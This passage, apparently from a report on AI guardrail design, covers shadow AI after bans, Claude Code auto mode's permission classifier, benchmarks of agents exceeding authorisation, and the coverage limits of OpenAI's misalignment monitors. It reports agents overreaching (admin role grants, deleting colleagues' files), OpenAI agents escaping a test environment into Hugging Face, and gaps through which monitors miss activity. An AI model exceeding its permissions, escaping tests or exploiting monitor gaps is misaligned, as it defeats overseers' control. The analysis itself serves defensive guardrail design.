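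Another common reason people use unapproved AI is that they have no approved tool. BlackFog reports that 63 percent of respondents considered it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company provided no approved option. This suggests that providing a good tool would reduce unapproved use, but the figure measures attitudes, and people who say they would accept an approved tool may still keep using the one they have.

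Supplying an AI tool doesn't end unapproved use. According to Project NANDA, employees at over 90 percent of companies regularly used personal AI tools, and 40 percent of companies had bought official subscriptions, so at least 30 percent must have had both. The research is small, with interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders, but other surveys are consistent with it. In the Cybernews survey, 52 percent of employees said their employer provided approved tools, and only 33 percent said those tools fully met their needs. BlackFog found that 34 percent used the free version of a tool when their company had approved the paid version.

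None of these surveys followed the same workers before and after their employer gave them an approved AI tool, so the claim that approved alternatives reduce shadow AI is plausible but largely untested. An employer could test it by giving licences to some teams a few months before others and comparing how much each group uses personal AI accounts on company devices.

Guardrails probably push people toward unapproved AI by making the approved tool less useful. A biologist whose company assistant refuses every question about viruses can't use it for work on them. But the reasons reported in these surveys don't include blocked requests, so a deployer can't use the surveys to estimate how many people switch because of a guardrail.

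### What happened when Italy lost ChatGPT

The best-known evidence on what people do when they lose an AI tool comes from Italy. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users there. OpenAI restored access on April 28. The ban was sudden and affected only Italy, so researchers could compare Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere in Europe.

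Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Among users in Italy who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the daily chance of publishing a software release fell by about 50 percent on the first two business days of the country's ChatGPT ban, then recovered.

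Meanwhile, Italians were looking for ways around the ban. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than expected on the first working day and 21 points higher on average over the week, on a 100-point scale of search interest. Use of "bridges" to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 9 percent that week. Bridges are entry points that are hard for firewalls to recognise. Use of ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

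Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers probably lost a couple of days finding a workaround and then carried on. The evidence for this is weaker than the 50 percent fall makes it seem. Only about 2.4 percent of these users published a release on a given day, so the true fall could have been anywhere from about 10 to 90 percent. Three other measures of output showed no significant effect, and users without an affiliation showed no significant effect on any measure. The search and Tor data cover everyone in Italy, so they don't show that the programmers whose releases recovered were the ones who got around the ban.

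A year later, the same researchers replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They compared more than 36,000 users over the four working days after the ban and four working days the week before. They found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, although Italians closed fewer of the problems people had reported in their projects. Less experienced users became about 10 percent more likely to produce something on the first two business days after the ban.

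In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied 88,022 users over 16 weeks and found the reverse for beginners. Productivity, measured by counting new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 8.7 percent in the first week and by 6.4 percent over the whole ban. It fell by 15.2 percent for the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently and did not change significantly for more experienced users.

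The studies used different comparison countries and measured different things. In 2024, Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each user did in a week. These differences might explain why one study found an overall effect and the other did not, but they don't obviously explain why beginners gained in one and lost in the other.

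The fall in output that Bonabi and colleagues found is evidence that the ban stopped some people from using ChatGPT. If every programmer had kept using it through a VPN, output would probably not have fallen much after the first few days. Their weekly estimates show a loss of about 8 percent in the first week, almost none in the third and about 7 percent in the fourth, which is too erratic to show whether people gradually regained access.

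Bonabi and colleagues also checked whether programmers switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban did not affect. Anyone who switched should have lost less output in programming languages that Copilot fully supported. Output fell by 5.2 percent in projects that used only those languages and by 8.5 percent in projects that used only other languages. Bonabi and colleagues see no evidence of switching in this, because the two estimates are statistically compatible. But switching would produce a gap in this direction, so some programmers may well have switched.

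Output is an ambiguous measure of whether a ban pushes people to unapproved AI. Steady output during a ban could mean that people kept their access or that the tool was not helping them much.

### From a country to a workplace

A workplace block is easier to get around in one important way, because an employee can still use ChatGPT on a personal phone. In Italy, people lost access on their phones and home computers too, so they needed a VPN or something similar. There are also many more tools to choose from now. Bonabi and colleagues maintain that no rival general-purpose chatbot was publicly available in the countries they studied, though Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Bard were.

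However, an employer has more control over its staff than Italy had over internet users. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks. Employers can also punish staff. In PagerDuty's survey, 48 percent of employees who had used AI outside company policy said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning.

The Italian ban also removed a whole tool, whereas a guardrail usually blocks a small share of requests. Someone who loses one request in 200 has much less reason to leave than someone who loses all of them, but can still take the blocked request elsewhere. And nobody in Italy had to choose between a tool their employer monitored and one it didn't. The ban can show that some people quickly look for a way around a restriction, but not how much confidential data would move from a company's approved assistant to personal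 accounts.

### Other evidence on prohibition

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in several countries, including China, Russia and Iran. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) trained a classifier to recognise scientific abstracts that ChatGPT had polished, and ran it on preprints. By August 2023, about 12.6 percent of the preprints showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7 percent higher in the countries without legal access. The gap appeared before China's first major legal chatbot opened to the general public.

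Higher use in restricted countries doesn't mean the restriction increased use. More than 80 percent of the papers from restricted countries came from China, where scientists who write in English as a second language have more reason to want help. Bao and colleagues therefore also compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still higher in the restricted ones. Their study is good evidence that a block with easy workarounds may stop few motivated people, but their data can't show whether blocking made anyone want the tool more.

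A randomised experiment gives a rough idea of how many people stop. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, paid 720 people on an online task platform to summarise medical abstracts and randomly varied the restrictions:

| Restriction | Estimated share using an AI model |
|---|---|
| None | 27.6% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% |
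| Text shown as an image, which prevents copying | 21.5% |
| Direct request and image | 15.9% |

With both restrictions, about six in ten of the people who would have used AI still used it. These were strangers doing a short task on their own computers, with little to lose if caught. Employees risk their jobs, so more of them may obey, but they also have more to gain from a tool that saves them time every day.

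If 58 percent of the harm also reappeared after a workplace block, reviewers would need to avert only about 18 percent of the harm to make logging the better choice in the cost rule's worked example. If nobody reads the log, the deployer should still block.

The survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG seems to offer direct evidence that bans backfire. Behaviour such as breaking AI policies or uploading company information to public tools was most common among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI, at 67 percent, compared with 56 percent where a policy guided its use and 33 percent where there was no policy. The report suggests that outright bans may be ineffective.

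However, these percentages cover only employees who use AI, so they leave out anyone who obeyed a ban and stopped. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 employees use AI and 20 of them do so improperly, which is 33 percent. If the company then bans AI and only 24 people continue, 16 of them improperly, the rate doubles to 67 percent even though the number of people misusing AI falls from 20 to 16. Not having a policy also lowers an employer's figure, because its employees have no policy to break.

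Misuse can also lead to a ban. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, report that Samsung banned generative AI in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. A survey taken afterwards would have found both a ban and a history of misuse at the company, though the misuse came first. Canale and Soulis also cite a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves risk close to its level under baseline measures, but that result depends on what the model's designers assumed about employees.

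The clearest accounts of people moving to unapproved AI come from interviews. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked at companies that did not allow generative AI. Some of the eight admitted to using it secretly, and three participants described using it on a personal laptop but not on their company devices. One participant felt caught between breaking the rule and being slower than colleagues. Obeying a ban is unusually hard for people who depend on AI to make up for inaccessible software, so they may evade bans more often than most employees. Their accounts still show how a ban can move AI use from company devices to personal ones.

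### What the deployer loses when use moves

When an employee moves to a personal account, the deployer can no longer block or log their requests. If the guardrail had logged the original request without blocking it, the deployer would at least know who sent which data and could limit the damage, for example by changing a leaked password. After the move, the deployer may learn of the disclosure only if something goes wrong. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) makes the same point about critical infrastructure, warning that personal accounts and consumer tools reduce an organisation's ability to see and audit how its staff use AI.

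Moving to an unapproved tool can also make the harm worse. Suppose a customer list pasted into the company's own assistant does $100 of harm on average, because a contract limits what the provider may do with it, and the same list pasted into a free consumer account does $1,000. If the guardrail blocks the list and 20 percent of employees then paste it into a free account, the average harm after a block is $200. This makes d equal to 2 in the cost rule, so blocking is worse than logging even if nobody reads the log.

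The deployer can also misread the remaining log. After a company starts blocking, flagged requests tend to fall whether employees comply or switch to unapproved AI, so the log looks much the same either way. Veselovsky and colleagues warned of a similar effect in their experiment, where disabling copying and pasting removed one way to detect workers who kept using AI. Restrictions may also make people less willing to admit using AI. Of 31 workers whose answers showed near-certain signs of AI use, only 11 admitted it. In PagerDuty's survey, 39 percent of office workers said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk being told it wasn't allowed.

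An employer can regain some visibility into unapproved AI use by monitoring its network for connections to AI services. Canale and Soulis explain why this works less well for agents than for chatbots. Network monitoring doesn't show which program opened a connection, doesn't cover laptops outside the company network, and can't detect a model that runs entirely on the laptop. An agent can also reach a model through a reseller or a relay with an innocuous name, and its user can often switch routes by changing one setting.

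One detector of unapproved agents runs on Windows laptops and looks for several kinds of evidence, such as configuration files and connections to known AI services. In a small test with 12 artificial agents, it detected every agent in most runs and did not flag any of the lookalike programs that connected to other services. But it caught an intermittently running agent in only about one scan in three, and it missed very short-lived agents. To protect employees' privacy, it never reads content, so an employer would learn that an unapproved agent was running but not which files it had sent. A guardrail's log would have recorded much more. Software on company laptops also can't detect AI use on an employee's own phone.

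### Users who stop, and leaks that a block prevents

One argument for blocking is that some people comply. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 27 percent of employees never intentionally used AI at work, and 14 percent of those, or about 4 percent of all employees, said one reason was that AI tools were not approved or allowed. Only 6 percent reported that their organisation had banned generative AI. The two groups don't overlap completely, because some people avoid AI without a formal ban, but bans and missing approvals seem to keep a fair number of people from using it. Surveys of shadow AI tend to overlook these people because they have no unapproved use to report.

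Blocks probably work best against mistakes. An employee may paste a spreadsheet into a chatbot without noticing a column of bank details. If a guardrail blocks the request and explains why, the employee can delete the column and continue, so the block should almost never drive them to an unapproved tool. An employee who wants help with a confidential contract, however, has a strong reason to try another tool. Mistakes may be common. In PagerDuty's survey, 34 percent had entered customer data into public AI tools, and 29 percent of those who used AI for work were unsure whether their use was allowed.

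Blocking the worst disclosures may still be better than logging them, even if much of the harm moves to unapproved AI. In the earlier example of leaked passwords and rude language, where nobody reviews the log, blocking the passwords is worthwhile unless more than 99.8 percent of the harm reappears elsewhere. A deployer worried about unapproved AI can keep blocking passwords but stop blocking rude language, which removes 810 wrongful blocks a week and gives users fewer reasons to leave.

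## Responses between logging and blocking

A deployer can also keep blocking but reduce the harm from each wrongful block. This lowers the cost C in the cost rule, and with it the precision a guardrail needs before blocking is worthwhile, so the deployer can block more kinds of violation with the same classifier. The harm is easiest to reduce with agents, because an agent that meets a refusal can often try another approach without interrupting anyone.

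### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In auto mode, a proposed action can take one of three routes, according to Anthropic:

- Fixed rules immediately allow harmless actions, such as reading or searching files. Users can add narrow rules of their own, for example to let the agent run a code formatter.
- Edits to files inside the project also go ahead unchecked, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
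- A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

Users can also write rules that always deny an action or always ask the user to approve it. According to Anthropic's documentation, these rules take effect before the classifier runs.

The classifier starts with a fast check that gives a one-word answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, this check flagged 8.5 percent of the harmless ones. A slower check then reasons about each flagged action before deciding. With both checks, the share of harmless actions flagged fell to 0.4 percent, the figure used in the earlier worked example, so the slower check cleared about 95 percent of the harmless actions that the fast check had flagged.

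The slower check releases some real violations too. On Anthropic's 52 real cases, the fast check alone missed 6.6 percent, while the two checks together missed 17 percent. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, misses rose from 1.8 to 5.7 percent. At the earlier example's rate of 100 violations per million actions, the slower check would spare about 81,000 harmless actions and let through about ten more violations.

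A second check doesn't always help this much. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tested one that released only 23 of 73 wrongly flagged calls, which lowered the share of harmless tasks that ran into a block from 32.9 to 26.3 percent. Anthropic's fast check is deliberately overcautious, so it probably leaves more obvious mistakes for the slower check to correct.

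Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. The agent therefore can't talk the classifier into approving something, and instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page don't reach it. But if the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", the classifier may not be able to tell whose job that is.

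In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

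Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, which helped lower the miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12 to 7 percent.

### Why a false positive costs one retry

When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode denies an action, Claude Code tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and auto mode denied the agent's attempt to grant a role with full administrative control. The agent can then request a narrower role, and the user may not need to step in.

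A guardrail with a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent that ended the session at the first denial would wrongly end about 55 percent of sessions with 200 checked actions. Anthropic writes that a false positive in auto mode leads to a single retry, and that the agent usually finds another way.

The lower cost can reverse the choice between logging and blocking. In the earlier worked example, logging with very good review cost $4,150 and blocking cost $20,000. If each of the 4,000 wrongful blocks costs only a ten-cent retry, the blocks cost $400 in total, and blocking becomes the cheaper option. Some retries will fail, and those might still cost $5 each. Blocking is still cheaper if the agent recovers from more than about four in five false positives, but Anthropic doesn't report how often it recovers.

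Retries cause little disruption only while denials are rare. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the session if it is running from a script with no user to ask. With only the fast check, a session of 200 harmless actions would average 17 denials, and about a quarter of such sessions would reach 20. With both checks, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to average 20 denials. Three wrong denials in a row would be extremely rare if the errors were independent, but an agent that retries with a similar command may well be wrongly denied again.

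The limits also stop an agent that keeps trying to do something it shouldn't. But they send the decision back to a user who may approve by habit, as Anthropic's paid testers did with most of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. A prompt that appears only after repeated denials is much rarer than an ordinary one, so it may get more attention.

Customer data don't show how often the denials are correct. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial. Anthropic calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But if sessions averaged about 26 checked actions, a 0.4 percent false-positive rate alone would produce the same figure.

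A guardrail can also let a command run and undo it afterwards. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the test system rolls back any command that the guardrail blocks and tells the agent why. The paper also tests YoloFS, which holds the agent's file changes for the user to inspect or reverse, without blocking anything. Undoing works well for files on the agent's own machine, but not for an email or a payment.

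### Why another test found an 81 percent miss rate

Auto mode had a miss rate of 81 percent on AmPermBench, Ji and colleagues' benchmark of ambiguous tasks, compared with Anthropic's figure of 17 percent. In its 128 tasks, an agent has to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete old files or branches (separate lines of work on a code project). One reason for the gap is unchecked edits to project files, which account for 51 of the 115 violations that auto mode missed. Often the usual command was missing, so the agents edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects instead.

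The violations in AmPermBench were also harder to recognise. The benchmark puts permitted and forbidden targets with similar names side by side, so an agent can mistakenly delete a colleague's file instead of the user's. Somebody had noticed each of Anthropic's 52 cases, so they were probably more conspicuous than average. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workloads and don't claim that their result contradicts Anthropic's.

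The results suggest that auto mode reacted more to how dangerous an action looked than to whether the user had authorised it. When tasks moved from a low-risk area to a high-risk one, misses fell from 88 to 75 percent and wrongful blocks rose from 9 to 35 percent. Overall, the agent completed 32.8 percent of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7 percent with no permission checks.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later found a more basic reason for the high miss rate. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, they ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The automatic checks missed 54, 93 and 80 percent of the violations, respectively. But 132 of the 143 violations broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asks the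 agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't say whose files they are.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to a user called alex and a component called auth. They resubmitted the same actions to the same checks:

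| Product | Violations missed, original request | Violations missed, limits stated | Wrongful blocks, original request | Wrongful blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for Claude Code are rough because they are based on only 24 violations. Claude Code missed 13 of them in the original run, and 10 and 16 in the two runs where Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same actions.

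Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, whereas most changes to a guardrail reduce one by increasing the other. The agents also proposed no violations in 384 runs when they redid all the tasks with the limits stated. However, these limits came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, and a real user would forget some. A company could write down its standing limits once, such as never deleting a colleague's files, but nobody has yet measured how well partial instructions work.

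Using a more capable model did not remove the need for clear limits. When Yang and colleagues switched Claude Code's check to Claude Opus 5.5, the number of missed violations fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. But the new model refused to answer every time the slower check called it, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On 224 legitimate actions from another benchmark, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

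Codex had a different problem, even with the limits stated. Its check rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how much damage the action could do. It approved 16 of the 30 violations that it rated as poorly authorised and medium risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. Yang and colleagues count these as errors. A deployer who weighs missed violations against blocked work might accept some of them, because letting a small violation through can do less harm than blocking a lot of legitimate work, but would at least want them logged.

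### Asking only about doubtful actions

Auto mode mostly allows or denies. A guardrail that can also ask the user can better handle actions that are harmless for one person but unwanted by another. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) trained a small model to choose between executing an action, asking about it and refusing it. The model is meant to refuse actions that would be unacceptable whatever the user wanted, and to ask when the user's intention or the action's target is unclear.

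The model gives each option a probability. If refusal is the most likely, the guardrail refuses. Otherwise it calculates

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and executes the action if q is at least as high as a threshold that the deployer sets. Suppose the model gives 60 percent to executing, 30 percent to asking and 10 percent to refusing. Then q is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. With a threshold of 0.65 the action goes ahead, and with 0.68 the user gets a question. Changing the threshold never turns a refusal into permission.

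The deployer can therefore make one guardrail stricter for some services without retraining it. In the tests, the threshold that best balanced unnecessary questions against missed ones was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

At a threshold of 0.68, Safety Sentry chose the right response for 91 percent of the test actions, compared with 73 percent for the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7. Safety Sentry asked about 5 percent of the actions it should have executed, and executed 5 percent of those it should have asked about. It also took account of users' preferences, such as a note that someone wants to confirm anything irreversible. On pairs of cases where such a note changed the right answer, Safety Sentry was correct 87 percent of the time with the note, compared with 57 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

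The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it was trained on thousands of examples labelled the same way as the test, while the other models received only written instructions. On an email service absent from its training data, its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank from 18 points to less than 5, and it responded with an unnecessary question to 16 percent of the actions it should have executed.

About a third of the actions in the test set also called for a question, far more than in ordinary work. Suppose instead that 100 of every 10,000 actions do and the rest are safe to execute. At the error rates from the main test, Safety Sentry would produce questions for about 95 doubtful actions and 500 safe ones, so only about one question in six would be necessary. The total of nearly 600 is not far below the 720 prompts per 10,000 actions that manual approval would have produced in OpenAI's sample.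 A deployer who wants to avoid approval fatigue would probably have to lower the threshold and let more doubtful actions go ahead without a question.

Chen and colleagues measured whether Safety Sentry prompted users at the right time, but not whether users answered correctly. Each check took 1.57 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for Llama Guard, partly because Safety Sentry generates its reason and a question for the user.

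### Replacing a dangerous action with a safe one

For some agents, blocking an action can itself be dangerous. If a guardrail refuses the steering command of a car heading for an obstacle, the car hits it. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a guardrail called ReGuard that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one.

ReGuard needs a measure of how far the system is from failure. In the driving tests, this was the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, which can be written ℓ. The guardrail estimates

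V = max over all possible courses of action of (the lowest value ℓ reaches along the way)

If V is negative, the agent can no longer avoid a crash. Before each move, ReGuard estimates the same quantity, assuming the agent makes the proposed move and then does its best to stay safe. If the result is zero or less, ReGuard replaces the move with the safest one it can find. A car may still be several metres from a wall when it becomes too late to turn, so a guardrail that checks only whether the next move causes a crash would not react in time.

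Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard in a driving simulation with a version of Llama Guard that they had retrained to detect imminent crashes and stop the car. Llama Guard had the lowest crash rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever Llama Guard intervened. The car reached its destination no more often with Llama Guard than with no guardrail. With ReGuard, it arrived more often for every driving model they tested.

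When ReGuard did all the driving, it arrived safely in 77 percent of runs and failed in 19 percent. It also underestimated the danger of some moves. It classified as unsafe in advance only 56 percent of those that led to a crash despite its attempts to recover.

The advantage was smaller in a shopping test, where an agent had to get a basket below $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting baskets, and so did GPT-4o without special training. The smaller models succeeded from four or five. One of them removed items without accounting for the expensive ones that would still be in the basket when it ran out of moves.

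Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions end badly. Distance to a wall and money left in a budget are easy to measure, but it is much harder to measure how close an agent is to leaking a secret or offending a customer. For most office agents, it is more practical to return the reason for a denial and let the agent find its own alternative.

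### Partial answers from chatbots

A chatbot can also do something between answering and refusing. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how people react to different kinds of refusal. They gave 480 participants eight requests each, with an invented motive for each request, and collected 3,840 ratings of prewritten answers. One request was for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted coffee-table book or to rework into something offensive. The answers came in five styles:

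- a flat refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a refusal that offers related information
- a partial answer, with general information but nothing specific enough to act on
- a full answer

Participants liked full answers best. Every other style lowered their ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again, but partial answers lowered them less than half as much as flat refusals did. The motive participants had been given made almost no difference to their ratings.

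People therefore preferred a full answer even when playing someone who wanted to cause harm, so satisfaction does not measure safety. A company that tuned its guardrail to raise user ratings would weaken it, because ratings improve whether the extra answers go to legitimate or malicious users.

The participants were also only pretending to need an answer, so a refusal may have annoyed them less than it would annoy someone with a deadline. The study used single exchanges, and the participants were Americans recruited online. It shows which refusals people dislike least, but not how many people would switch to another tool after a flat refusal.

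Partial answers may mislead users in a way that the ratings don't capture. In the study, these answers were deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything was missing. A nurse with a legitimate question about overdoses might think such an answer was complete, and so have no reason to rephrase the question or report a false positive. A chatbot could give the general information and say what it has left out, but Zheng and colleagues did not test this. Refusals with an explanation were rated relatively well on transparency.

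A guardrail outside the model usually can't write a partial answer itself. The deployer has to send the flagged request either to a model instructed to answer in general terms or to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5's fallback. Chatbots rarely give partial answers unprompted. Zheng and colleagues found that nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used them less than other kinds of refusal. The automatic scoring models that developers use in training often ranked partial answers last.

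### Blocks that users can override

A guardrail can also stop a request and let the user overrule it. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can ask the user for permission after an ordinary denial. Attempts to send code or secrets outside the company fall under what Anthropic calls "hard denies", which the classifier is designed never to approve. To go ahead anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Leaving auto mode takes a couple of keystrokes, so a hard deny is better at preventing absent-minded approval than at stopping a determined user. A rule that denies an action outright is stronger, because it applies even in bypass mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

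Some deployers may want users to give a reason before they override a block. An employee whose message contains a customer's bank details might write "customer asked for a copy" and then send the message. Writing a reason takes more effort than clicking, which should discourage some careless overrides, and the reason gives a reviewer something to check. But there seem to be no published figures on how often people override AI guardrails in this way, or how often their reasons are true.

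The closest evidence is about people who only had to click. Participants in Yan's experiment, for example, approved two thirds of the overreach, and Chrome users ignored most connection warnings. Requiring a reason would probably lower these rates, but by how much is unknown.

The cost rule can at least show what override rate a deployer could tolerate. Suppose that, in the same worked example, nine in ten legitimate users override the block, each spending 50 cents' worth of time writing a reason, and the rest give up and lose $5 each. The 4,000 false flags then cost $3,800, which is $16,200 less than with a strict block. But each real violation that gets through by an override costs $1,000, so the saving disappears if users override the block for more than about 16 of the 83 violations, or 20 percent. If they override it for two thirds, as Yan's participants did, the total cost is about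 $59,000, nearly three times that of a strict block.

Overrides therefore suit rules where a violation does little harm and the user often has relevant information that the guardrail lacks. They are a poor fit for rules against leaking passwords. A high override rate, like a high approval rate, can mean that the rule is wrong or that users are ignoring a good one. Checking a sample of users' stated reasons against what happened can help to tell which, unlike a record of clicks.

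## When logging alone protects

A log prevents harm only if someone, or some program, acts on what is in it. To estimate how much of the harm review will avert, a deployer can break the process into six links, all of which have to hold:

- The monitor covers the traffic in which the violation occurs.
- It detects the violation.
- Someone reads the flag.
- That person has the authority and the means to act.
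- They act in time.
- They can still undo the harm, or at least prevent a repetition.

### How the links multiply

If each link holds in 90 percent of the cases that reach it, the first five all hold in 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of cases. If responders can undo or prevent 90 percent of the harm in those cases, the log averts 53 percent of the total harm, even though each link seems reliable on its own.

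Coverage and detection matter just as much in blocking mode, because a guardrail can't stop a violation that it doesn't check for or detect. The other four links determine r, the share of a flagged violation's harm that review averts. At 90 percent each, they give an r of 66 percent, below the 76 percent at which logging became the better choice in the earlier worked example. Each would have to reach about 93 percent to bring r to 76 percent, and almost 99 percent to bring it to the 95 percent that the example assumed for very good review.

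When one link is weak, improving the others can make little difference. If people read only 10 percent of the flags and each of the other four of the first five links holds 90 percent of the time, a timely response follows 6.6 percent of violations. A classifier that detects 99 percent of violations would raise this to 7.2 percent. Getting people to read half the flags would raise it to 33 percent.

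### Traffic the monitor doesn't cover

OpenAI offers a monitor for agents that customers build on its models. It checks whether an agent is following its user's instructions when it does something consequential, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the protection depends on which of the company's programming interfaces (APIs) the customer's software uses, and how:

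| How the software sends requests | Monitored | Can alert the customer | Can stop the agent automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses API, using one of three supported ways to preserve the conversation's context | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, using none of them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chat Completions API | No | No | No |

This monitor doesn't cover the Chat Completions API, though other safety checks do. Two companies could therefore run the same model on the same task, and only one would find out that its agent had gone wrong.

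Even where the monitor works, customers have to set up a way to receive its alerts. Each alert contains only an identification number, which the customer's software uses to fetch the details. Those details may not include the reason for the alert, for example when the customer has arranged for OpenAI not to retain its data. OpenAI warns that the alerts are not a complete audit history, so a customer that keeps no records of its own may know that something happened but be unable to find out what.

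Coverage also failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' true capabilities. It maintains that the guardrails in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If that is right, a better detector would not have helped unless OpenAI had turned it on during the tests.

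### The review load

In the worked example, a million agent actions produced 83 true flags and about 4,000 false ones. At five minutes each, the roughly 4,080 flags take one person 340 hours to review, which is about two months of full-time work and four hours for every real violation. At $60 an hour, the review costs about $20,400, slightly more than the $20,000 cost of the wrongful blocks that logging was meant to avoid.

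Whether a team can keep up depends on how quickly the flags arrive. If the company's agents take a million actions a month, a little over two full-time reviewers are enough. If they take a million a day, the company needs 43 people working eight-hour shifts. With only 40, the backlog grows by 20 hours of reading every day, and after 20 days a new flag waits more than a full working day before anyone reads it. The team would still read 94 percent of the flags, so a manager who tracked only that figure could miss that responses were coming too late.

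Reading a random tenth of the flags would take 34 hours and find about eight of the 83 violations. That is a good way to estimate the guardrail's precision, but it offers little protection because most violations go unread. A deployer can instead add another automatic check before the flags reach people. Suppose the check clears 95 percent of the false flags but also wrongly clears 10 percent of the real ones. Reviewers would then need 23 hours to read about 275 flags, of which about 75 would be real violations. They are also more likely to keep paying attention when about one flag in four is a violation than when one in 49 is.

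When OpenAI monitors its own use of its models, it filters flags through automated layers before people respond. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four, in order: probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. These layers replace much of the human reading but require more computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports OpenAI's estimate that continuous monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work.

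### OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI published figures from an earlier version of this monitoring in March 2026. Its staff use coding agents that can reach some internal systems, including the code and documentation of some safeguards. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking read completed sessions, including the agents' actions and written reasoning. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor covered more than 99.9 percent of the traffic and reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their end. It gave suspicious sessions a category and a severity level, and alerted the teams responsible.

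Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as a model coherently scheming against its users.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to look at every one. Reading them all would take 83 hours at five minutes each, although a proper investigation would take longer. If there were 20 million sessions, the monitor raised one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions, whereas the classifier in the worked example flags about one action in 245.

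The low number could mean that the monitor is very precise or that it misses a lot. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI can't yet confidently measure the share of violations the monitor misses in ordinary traffic. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, and it found others they hadn't reported. But employees mostly report what they notice, so their reports are a weak test of whether the monitor catches subtle violations. The monitor also caught every attempt in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI acknowledges the test was easier than real use in several ways.

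For the same reason, the absence of top-severity alerts is weaker evidence than one would expect from the sample size. If there had been three top-severity cases and the monitor had only a 50% chance of catching each, it would have had a one in eight chance of missing all three.

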